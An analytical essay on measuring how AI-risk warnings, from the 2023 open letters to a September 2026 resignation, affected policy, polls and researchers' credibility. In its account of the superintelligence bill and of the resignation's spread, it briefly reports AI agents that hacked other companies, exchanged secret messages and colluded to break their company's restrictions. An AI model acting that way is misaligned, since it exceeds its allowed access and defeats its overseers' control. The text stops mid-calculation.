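Measuring officials' views twice avoids relying on their memories. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, did this with random samples of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities. They surveyed 524 in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later, with the same questions. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose sharply:

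| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points in samples of this size, so the overall rise is almost certainly real. Republicans made up slightly more of the second sample, which would have lowered support. It is less certain that support rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, because the difference between the two rises was not statistically significant.

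Officials' support for specific policies did not change significantly, and neither did their expectations about things like jobs, surveillance and war. They may have wanted regulation without having any particular rule in mind. But each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so about 170 people answered each one per year. The survey could easily have missed a change of less than about 11 points.

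This is rare evidence about policymakers from before and after the 2023 letters. But like the Swiss survey, it can't separate the effects of the letters from those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or the effects of one letter from those of another. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences at the same time, though they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the wider surge in regulation. The two samples also contain different people, so nobody can check whether the officials who changed their minds were the ones who had heard of a letter. The list of possible AI impacts also left out extinction, the one worry that would have suggested the influence of the letters more than that of the chatbots.

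The CAIS statement came out on 30 May, probably while the second survey was still under way. If records of the interview dates still exist, researchers could compare the officials who answered before that date with those who answered after. With about 250 officials in each group, support for regulation would have to differ by nearly 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

These officials also had little power over AI. In the two surveys combined, 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about it in the next few years. A prime minister's staff, who get briefings directly from AI companies, may respond to different things.

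### From a mention to an enforced rule

"Influenced policy" can mean anything from a sentence in a speech to a fine. Each step in this table usually costs politicians more than the one before, so fewer warnings get that far:

| Policy response | Example |
|---|---|
| Mention | Sunak quotes the CAIS statement |
| Hearing | A parliamentary committee questions Clifford about the summit |
| Bill | US state legislators introduce 191 bills on AI in 2023 |
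| Enacted rule | 14 of those bills become law that year |
| Enforced rule | A regulator fines a company or blocks a release |

Counting bills can overstate a warning's effect on policy. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills introduced in the states rose by 440 percent in a year, but only 7 percent of them became law in 2023. The laws they describe cover subjects such as police use of AI, profiling and faked political advertisements. The open letters might have made legislators more interested in AI generally, but their organizers had not asked for these laws.

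The summit's results count for more than a hearing but less than an enacted rule. Clifford told the committee that the declaration 28 countries signed was not a treaty, and that the companies could in theory walk away from their agreement on safety testing "tomorrow". Sunak said in his October speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". But he also put £100 million of public money, a stronger commitment than a quotation, into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

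*TIME* reported that the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025. However, the government had asked the companies for their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and gave up when they refused. The institute often didn't disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. Proving that the letters caused the summit would therefore show that they led to voluntary testing, but not to any rule that companies had to obey.

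### Opposition as a policy cost

A warning can also provoke people to block the policies it calls for. Showing this requires evidence that an opponent noticed the warning and worked harder against regulation because of it, and that a bill failed or was weakened as a result. Evidence would include lobbying records, fundraising appeals that quote the warning, and the founding dates of opposing groups. If a group was already fighting the bill just as hard before the warning, the claim that the warning provoked it fails a hoop test. If a legislator withdrew support from a bill and privately blamed an open letter, that would be close to smoking-gun evidence.

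In late 2025 Fortune covered an attack on a "doomer industrial complex" by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. The attack shows that organized warnings had gained a powerful opponent, but not that any single warning provoked him, since it came more than two years after the letters of 2023 and targeted a whole movement and its funders.

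A company may also oppose a rule because it expects the rule to cost it money, with or without an open letter. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

The institute argues that fears about existential risk often drew policymakers' attention away from the harm that companies were already doing. To trace this, an analyst would need to find a specific measure, such as one on discrimination by AI, that lost its sponsor, its staff or its place on the timetable to work on extinction risk.

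Some evidence from the week of the summit suggests that the focus on future risks did not reduce attention to present harms. Two days before the summit began, the White House issued an executive order that dealt largely with bias, lost jobs and national security. At the summit, British officials demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the parliamentary committee that the split between present and future risks was "massively oversold". Mian was defending his own department's event, so the demonstration is better evidence than his opinion. Present harms might still have received more attention at a summit with a different theme.

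Analysts have to trace support and opposition together, because both can affect the same bill. Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing without a public warning letter. The supporters the letter wins for the bill would alone raise that to 30 percent, but the opponents it provokes bring it down to 15. The letter's net effect is −5 percentage points, but an analyst who interviewed only the supporters would report +10.

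## Measuring lost credibility among the public and researchers

People who quietly stop taking a warning seriously are harder to notice than opponents of a bill, who usually speak up. Suppose an organization that signed an open letter asks 40 officials a year for meetings. Twenty agreed in the year before the letter, and 14 agree in the year after. The staff remember the 14 meetings, but they may not notice that there were six fewer unless they kept a record of refusals. Even with a record, they couldn't be sure the letter caused the drop, because one of that size often happens by chance.

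Mobilization gains are easier to see than credibility losses because new members fill in a form. The losses can also take years to matter, since an official who dislikes a letter in 2023 may not need advice on AI until 2026. And they can affect people who had nothing to do with the letter. If a letter lowers trust in its author by 10 points and in ten similar organizations by 1.5 points each, those organizations lose 15 points in total, more than the author does. The author's polling about itself would not measure that loss.

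An organization that signed a public letter about AI risk can test whether its signature makes officials less likely to meet with it. It could email officials the same meeting request in two randomly assigned versions, only one of which mentions that it signed the letter. To reliably detect a fall in acceptances from 50 to 35 percent, it would need to send about 170 emails of each version, which is more than most small groups send in a year.

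### Trust in the speaker, the claim and the group

*Advocacy*, a study of 47 climate scientists, defines credibility as how highly a lay audience esteems scientists' assertions. That covers several attitudes that can change separately, so a survey should ask about each:

| Attitude | Possible survey question |
|---|---|
| Trust in the speaker | How much do you trust the Future of Life Institute as a source of information about AI? |
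| Belief in the claim | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? |
| Regard for the group | In general, how much do you trust people who warn about the dangers of AI? |

The questions about the speaker and the group are adapted from *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025). Participants in that study answered questions about one environmental scientist and about environmental scientists in general, on a scale from "not at all" to "a great deal".

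Someone might suspect that Elon Musk signed the pause letter to slow down his competitors and still think the letter's argument was right. The doubts about Jacob Coxon's motives in September 2026 were also more about him than about his claim. A reader can also trust an organization and disagree with its forecast.

The question also has to name the right people. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans in November 2026 about the leaders of major AI companies. Some of those leaders have warned about AI, but people may distrust them because of layoffs or data centers. A low rating therefore wouldn't show that the warnings had damaged their credibility.

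### What advocacy costs scientists

Climate scientists have worried about losing credibility for longer than AI researchers have, and most of the experiments are about them. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University led an experiment in which participants read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six kinds of Facebook post by him. A colleague of Kotcher's describes it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* Five of the six kinds of post did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. Wilson could discuss policy options or urge people to act without losing credibility. The 1,235 participants became more suspicious only when he argued for new nuclear power plants, as Pacific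 Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported in 2017.

A scientist's loss of credibility seems to depend more on what they recommend than on whether they speak out. If that applies to AI, the CAIS statement, which recommends almost nothing specific, should have put its signatories' credibility at less risk than the pause letter did.

Advocacy can be much more expensive when it takes sides between political parties. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, randomly assigned Americans the following summer to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. The table shows the effect of the endorsement on 3,885 people, in standard deviations:

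| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All four losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the largest gain among Biden supporters was. Trust in US scientists in general fell 15 to 25 percent as much as trust in *Nature*, though most of those scientists had no say in the endorsement.

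Zhang also measured a kind of loss that usually goes unobserved. The survey offered participants a choice of sources for articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters, 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37 percent of those who had read about the redesign. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the two candidates. It also had no clear effect on belief in human-caused climate change, so people trusted *Nature* less without giving up a claim that it supported.

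Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin reanalyzed the answers from Zhang's study in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, but this can't show whether other people would react the same way. An open letter about AI is also much less partisan than a candidate endorsement. Zhang's result would become more relevant if the public came to associate the warnings with one party. The partisan split of September 2026 suggests this is possible.

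Two later studies of scientists who protest seem to contradict each other. In one, Dablander and colleagues had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against offshore drilling. Some read that only ordinary citizens took part, others that a scientist also endorsed the protest, and others that the scientist joined it. Trust in environmental scientists hardly differed between these groups. The data were 38 times as likely if the scientist's role had no effect on trust as if it had one.

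Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, found that activism can lower a scientist's credibility. In one experiment, 636 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One taught classes and organized lectures, and the other organized street protests and had been arrested for trying to block a train. Readers' confidence in the scientist's findings averaged 8.2 out of 10 for the teacher and 6.7 for the protester. Their trust in the scientist's whole field averaged 5.5 out of 7 after reading about the teacher and 5.1 after reading about the protester. Another experiment, with 491 other people, tested milder activism by comparing a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave talks and interviews. Readers rated the activist only 0.2 points lower for competence on a 7-point scale, and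 they agreed with both scientists about equally.

The studies differ in what they compared the protesting scientist with. Dablander and colleagues asked about trust in the individual scientist only when that scientist had endorsed or joined the protest, so they could not have detected whether doing either reduced trust. An earlier experiment by Friedman also had no scientist who had done neither, and it too found no loss of credibility. Thürmer and colleagues reused Friedman's description of the arrested scientist, and their readers rated that scientist about as credible as Friedman's readers had. They detected a loss of credibility only because they added a scientist who didn't protest.

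That explains the disagreement about the whole field less well, because Dablander and colleagues asked about the field even when no scientist was involved. Perhaps reading about any environmental protest lowers trust in environmental scientists, which would have affected all versions of their experiment equally. People in the other experiment may also have exaggerated the contrast between the two scientists because they read about both, one after the other. A small loss of trust in the field is plausible, but these two studies don't establish it.

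Campaigners will have trouble noticing lost credibility if they ask other activists. Confidence in the protester's findings was 1.8 points lower than in the teacher's among participants who did not consider themselves activists, but only 0.8 points lower among those who did.

Signing an open letter is more like attending a rally than blocking a train, so these experiments suggest that most signatories would lose little credibility. But none of the experiments concerned AI. Most people have had decades to form an opinion of climate scientists and may never have heard of the Center for AI Safety. A single episode could improve or damage their view of a little-known organization much more than their view of a familiar group.

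### Crying wolf

Some critics fear a slower kind of loss, in which each warning that doesn't come true makes people less likely to believe the next. How much trust a warner ought to lose depends on what the warning predicted. For a listener who is unsure whether the warner is a good judge,

odds of good judgment, after = odds before × (chance of no disaster if the warner is right / chance of no disaster if the warner is wrong)

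Suppose a listener is 50 percent confident that a warner is right, and thinks there is no danger if the warner is wrong. If the warner gave an 80 percent chance of catastrophe within three years, three years without one should reduce the listener's confidence to about 17 percent. If the warner gave a 5 percent chance, the listener's confidence should fall only to about 49 percent.

By this standard, the uneventful years after the 2023 letters are little reason to doubt them. The CAIS statement gave no date or probability, and the six months in the pause letter were the length of the proposed pause, not a forecast of when disaster would strike. But some people may remember only that experts said AI would kill everyone, and may count each uneventful year against those experts. A warning that works can also lose credibility, because if companies fix a danger in time, the public sees only that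 nothing happened.

In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell in the year after November 2023, as one would expect if the "cry wolf" claim were true. But it had recovered by spring 2026, after more warnings and no extinction. The recovery is hard to reconcile with a large, permanent loss of belief. Concern might have risen further without the earlier warnings, though, and the temporary fall may reflect only changes in how YouGov ran the poll.

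Kestin and Soares found at Harvard that people who already knew a lot about AI risk changed their estimates less than newcomers did. People who have already heard an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, so the smaller change does not necessarily mean they were tired of repeated warnings.

In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had. This suggests that they were learning something about the journal and weren't just annoyed by a reminder of politics. If people treat failed forecasts the same way, a false alarm should do the most damage to organizations with a reputation for caution. This is only a guess, because Zhang did not study failed forecasts.

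A direct test would give everyone the same new warning about AI after showing them, at random, one of four short texts about the organization behind it:

- an earlier forecast with a date that has passed without the predicted event;
- an earlier warning with no date;
- an earlier forecast that came true;
- a description with no warning in it.

If people believe the new warning less after reading about the failed forecast than after reading about the undated warning, the failure has reduced the organization's credibility. If both texts reduce belief equally, people are probably tired of warnings. The test includes the successful forecast because an organization can gain trust over time as well as lose it.

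### AI researchers before and after the letters

Scientists who speak out can also lose the respect of their peers. *Advocacy* separates this fear from the fear of losing the public's respect. Peers' opinions matter a great deal for AI warnings because officials and journalists ask them whether the danger is real.

There is a baseline from before the letters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and reported the results in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It repeated most of the questions in October 2023, about fourteen months later, and published the comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents estimated the probability of three outcomes:

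| Outcome | Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | Median | 10% | 10% |
| | Mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | Median | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean | 14% | 9% |
| | Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

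The medians did not change, but when many people answer with round numbers like 5 and 10, the median can stay the same even if many answers shift. The means for the first two outcomes barely changed either. But only about 150 people answered each of those questions in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a change of about 4 points in either direction.

The fall from 48 to 38 percent is too large to attribute to chance. A critic of the letters could cite it as a sign that alarm had put researchers off, but researchers may instead have become more cautious about extreme predictions of any kind. The questions that named extinction directly showed no such fall. The average probability researchers gave to extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, though a reaction against talk of doom should not have made them less hopeful.

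Before any of the 2023 letters, the trend was in the opposite direction, with researchers becoming more worried. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50 percent rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. Even a rise in 2023 would therefore not have shown that the letters caused it.

All of these questions measure belief in the claim. A researcher could give extinction a 5 percent chance in both years but think much less of the Future of Life Institute in the second. One question in the 2023 survey came a little closer to measuring regard for the people who warn. It was about how far people's concerns about future AI risks result from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 percent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But the question covers everybody's concerns, including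 those of the public, whom researchers may always have thought confused. The answers also don't show whether the letters changed researchers' views.

In the same survey, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38 percent chose faster progress and 27 percent chose the current speed. But 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Some researchers put off by an organizer's call for a pause might therefore have supported a call for more safety research.

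### Later surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Other recent surveys asked different questions of different people, so they can't extend the AI Impacts series.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. The least concerned tended to be the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. Field reports that only 21 percent had heard of it. That figure is probably too low, because Field also puts 63 percent in the categories "never heard" and "only heard" combined, so the other 37 percent knew at least a little about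 it.

If many skeptics have never met the argument, their doubts are not a credibility loss, because they haven't lost trust in anyone making it. But Field's survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. The recruiting may also have strengthened the link between familiarity and concern, since 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, who were both familiar with the ideas and concerned. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety.

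Field also found that 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, which people often treat as opposites. A journalist who described those experts only as supporters of the warnings, or only as critics, would leave out one of their views.

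Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) took its headline from a University College London survey that let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. The 3 percent figure doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, because an open-ended question measures which concerns come to mind. Someone who thinks first of misinformation or lost jobs may still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent if asked.

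*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, reported a much more alarming result. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is much less severe than human extinction. Comparing that 10 percent with the 5 percent from 2023 would wrongly suggest that researchers' fear of extinction had doubled.

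### Who answers, and who has joined the field

Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. Of those who did, 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, which is about 6 percent of everyone contacted. The share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

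The true share is probably much closer to 38 percent than those limits suggest. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The median estimate of extinction risk was also 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have answered because they were worried. (The University College London survey was about 50 percent larger, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4 percent.)

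Even if a survey reliably measures the general level of worry in one year, measuring change also requires the same kinds of people to keep answering, and a loss of credibility could itself stop some of them. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are worried about AI and 600 are not. If 15 percent of each group answer a survey, 60 worried and 90 unworried people reply, so 40 percent of respondents are worried. Then a public letter annoys the unworried group. They associate the next survey with the letter's authors, and only 10 percent of them answer it, while the worried group responds at the same rate as before. Now 60 people from each group reply, so 50 percent of respondents are worried. The loss of trust looks like a gain in mobilization, although nobody has become more worried.

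AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who avoided its survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might account for around 10 percent of those who didn't answer, though the group doubts the share is that high. To see whether this avoidance has changed, it could compare response rates across years among people it invited more than once, especially those who had said earlier that they weren't worried.

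The field's membership changes too. If 500 newcomers join those 1,000 researchers and only 100 of the newcomers are worried, the share who are worried falls from 40 to 33 percent without anyone changing their mind. In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. Where it checked, authors from the original two had opinions very similar to everyone else's, so the expansion probably didn't distort the comparison much. But even the original two attract new authors every year. Surveying the same people each time would solve this problem, and asking when each person entered the field would reduce it.

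### What signatures count

Organizers often present a long list of signatures as evidence that experts have changed their minds. The number depends on three things:

signatures = researchers who agree × share the organizers reach × share of those who are willing to sign

AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey to about 20,000 researchers. If respondents were typical, about 7,600 of the 20,000 would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If a letter reached all 7,600, an increase in the share willing to sign from 5 to 15 percent would raise the number of signatures from 380 to 1,140, even if nobody's estimate of the danger had changed.

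That would still be a gain, because researchers who speak publicly can influence politicians and make it easier for colleagues to speak, but it would be a gain in mobilization rather than persuasion. Nearly half of the researchers surveyed in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, so the experts who signed the 2023 letters could easily have been people who were already worried.

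Signature lists are a poor measure of lost credibility, because researchers who regret signing usually stay on the list and those who refuse never appear on it. Organizers of a second letter could learn more by inviting everyone who signed the first to sign again and recording who declines and why. Some will decline only because they object to the new demands, so a refusal doesn't always mean lost trust in the organizers.

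To separate changes in researchers' beliefs from changes in their willingness to speak out, someone would have to survey a random sample of them privately before and after a letter. The researchers would estimate how likely a catastrophe is and say whether they would sign a public warning about it. If their estimates stay the same, a rise in willingness to sign means the letter has made it easier to speak out. A fall may mean it has made warning about AI embarrassing, even if the letter attracted a record number of signatures.

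## A worked case from September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their own technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Commentators soon connected the thread with a bill in Congress, a jump in public fear and a publicity campaign.

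To check such claims, an analyst first needs a precise question. For example, by the end of September 2026, how much had Coxon's public resignation changed the share of American adults concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with what would have happened if he had left quietly? The public resignation here includes his interviews and his colleagues' replies, because they would not have happened if he had said nothing. The analyst needs a separate question to measure the effect on trust in the people who warn about AI.

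### Day by day

| Date | Event | Relation to the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Earlier |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases its Astra model | Earlier |
| 8 September | Coxon posts the thread | The episode |
| 8 September | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction within ten years at over 10 percent | Reply |
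| 8 September | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appears on Joe Rogan's podcast | Same day |
| 9 September | Coxon appears on Fox News | Follow-up |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joins OpenAI's board | Probably unrelated |
| 10 September | YouGov asks Britons about AI ending human life | Poll |
| 13–15 September | Public First polls Americans for *Politico* | Poll |
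| 18 September | CBS News publishes a poll | Poll |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac University publishes a poll | Poll |

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) dates the resignation to Tuesday (8 September). X gives each post a number that encodes when it went up, and Lambert's *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) links to the main posts. Those numbers show that Coxon's first post went up at 8:04 p.m. New York time and Hubinger's reply at 9:27 p.m., so almost any American who answered a survey on 8 September belongs in the baseline.

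Kokotajlo's appearance is a confounder that no poll can remove, like the *TIME* op-ed published the same day as the pause letter. There were other confounders that week. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Christiano wrote that if people built superintelligence without better safeguards, they would probably lose control of it and most people could die.

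Two other events are harder to date. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development and that President Trump had dismissed warnings about extinction, but it gives no date for either. The date of Amodei's call matters for reading the *Politico* poll, which began on 13 September. If he spoke before then, his call could have influenced the answers as much as Coxon's thread did. An analyst would also want to know whether he spoke because of the thread, since his call would then be part of its effect.

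### The bill that came first

In his account of the political response to Coxon, Lichtenberg mentioned that Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. But Sanders's Senate office announced that bill on 3 September, five days before the thread, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) confirms the date, so the thread can't have caused the announcement.

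Sanders's office also gave its reasons. It pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI systems had hacked into other companies, and it described how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The office did not include any resignation among its reasons.

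The thread could still have affected what happened next, because on 3 September the bill was only "forthcoming". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The thread might have brought in co-sponsors for the bill or increased attendance at the briefing. To check the effect on attendance, an analyst could compare the list of senators who had accepted by the afternoon of 8 September with the list of those who came.

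Other reactions pass the test on timing. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The episode probably caused these reactions, though making a statement commits politicians to little.

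The warning also drew opposition from a senior Pentagon official, who dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. To count this as harm to policy, an analyst would have to show that the official or the administration worked harder against regulation afterwards. The Express Tribune wrote that Trump had "continued" to treat AI development as a priority, which suggests that his position had not changed.

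### Why this resignation spread

Lichtenberg compared the thread with two earlier resignation posts:

| Resignation | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

The view count for Coxon's post depends on when somebody checked it. On 10 September alone, Lichtenberg gave it as over 100 million and Fortune (2026) as over 150 million. Lichtenberg also wrote of "over 100 million accounts", but views and accounts differ because the same person can see a post several times. Even so, Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's.

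Seniority doesn't explain the difference, because Leike had led a safety team at OpenAI and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Anthropic's reputation for caution doesn't explain it either. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* called Coxon's departure "particularly striking" because of that reputation, but Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier to much less attention.

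Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger about data centers. Three organizations that track public opinion found that it turned against data centers in February and March 2026, after Leike's resignation and before Coxon's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area continued to grow, from 49 percent in late winter to 61 percent in early summer. If people were already angry with AI companies, more of them might have stopped to read a post that attacked two of those companies.

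Anger about data centers may have helped the thread spread, but it probably wasn't enough by itself. Leike's 2024 post got about six times as many views as Sharma's, although data centers were hardly a political issue then. Anger about an electricity bill is also very different from fear of extinction. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise as opposition to data centers grew.

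Lambert puts more weight on AI itself. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says events in 2026 had dried the ground. Those events included OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face and an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. This explanation has more support. Sanders's office was citing such incidents before the thread appeared, and Coxon told Axios that they had made the danger evident. However, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed their letter in July, just after one of the worst incidents, and Lichtenberg says the political response was weaker.

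Colleagues also backed Coxon in public. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account. Axios said Hubinger's post had made the warning "vastly more explosive". That is easy to believe, since readers can dismiss one unhappy employee more easily than the person in charge of the problem. If somebody saved the view counts from the 83 minutes before Hubinger replied, we could test this by checking whether the thread was already spreading unusually fast.

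The remaining explanation is partly luck. Lichtenberg describes the *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Whether this happens can depend on a small accident, such as which large account shares a post first. Luck would explain why Leike's and Sharma's posts don't fit any neat trend.

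A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so we can't tell from 100 million views whether Coxon was right. It can also make agreement look more common than it is, because people who disagree may keep quiet.

These causes probably worked only in combination, as a chatbot and an open letter may have in 2023. The evidence is strongest for the summer's incidents and the insiders' support, though luck probably mattered a lot too. Three resignations are far too few to measure how much each cause contributed. An organizer has little reason to expect the next resignation to do as well.

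### What the September polls asked

Within about three weeks, several pollsters asked Americans about AI and extinction. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for *Politico*. According to The Express Tribune, 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

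YouGov again asked Americans how concerned they were about AI ending humanity, and published the results by political outlook. On 10 September, it asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect".

To show a change, each of these questions needs a reading from before 8 September:

| Poll | Question | Same-question baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *Politico*/Public First | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | None reported |
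| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | None reported |
| Quinnipiac | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | March 2026 |
| CBS News | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Not established |
| YouGov, US | How concerned are you about AI ending humanity? | 2023 to spring 2026 |
| YouGov, Britain | Is AI ending all human life realistic? | Not established |

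(The wording in the table is shortened.)

The missing baselines make mistakes easy. In spring 2026, 45 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In September, Quinnipiac found 73 percent. Someone comparing the two figures could mistakenly conclude that Coxon had caused a 28-point rise in concern.

The questions differ too much for that. Something that could "potentially threaten" survival is less extreme than something that causes the end of the human race. The answer options also seem to have differed, since 18 percent of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while Quinnipiac's figures leave only 2 percent without a view. Among people who gave a view, concern was about 54 percent in YouGov's poll and 74 percent in Quinnipiac's. Leaving out those without a view therefore narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20, and the remainder combines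 the effects of the wording, the samples and everything that happened between the two polls.

Questions about slowing AI down can mislead in a similar way. In the *Politico* poll, 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac reported that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Support for stopping had not collapsed between the polls. Quinnipiac offered four answers, and 47 percent chose slowing down, which the *Politico* poll does not seem to have offered. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

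Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the only one here with both an earlier 2026 baseline and a September result for the whole public. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, which Quinnipiac called "little changed" since March. Opinion had started to sour before then. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, had already reported an increase in the share expecting more harm than good. The lack of much change since March makes it unlikely that the thread and the summer's incidents together had a large effect on people's general view of AI, but it doesn't rule out an effect on fear of extinction.

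There is also no sign that AI became a priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result. In early summer, The Argument had found that 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Salience was low in both polls, but they measured it differently, so they can't show whether it changed.

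### Liberals, conservatives and three years of events

The most striking September result comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |

It is tempting to treat conservatives as a comparison group and credit the resignation with

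(61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 20 points

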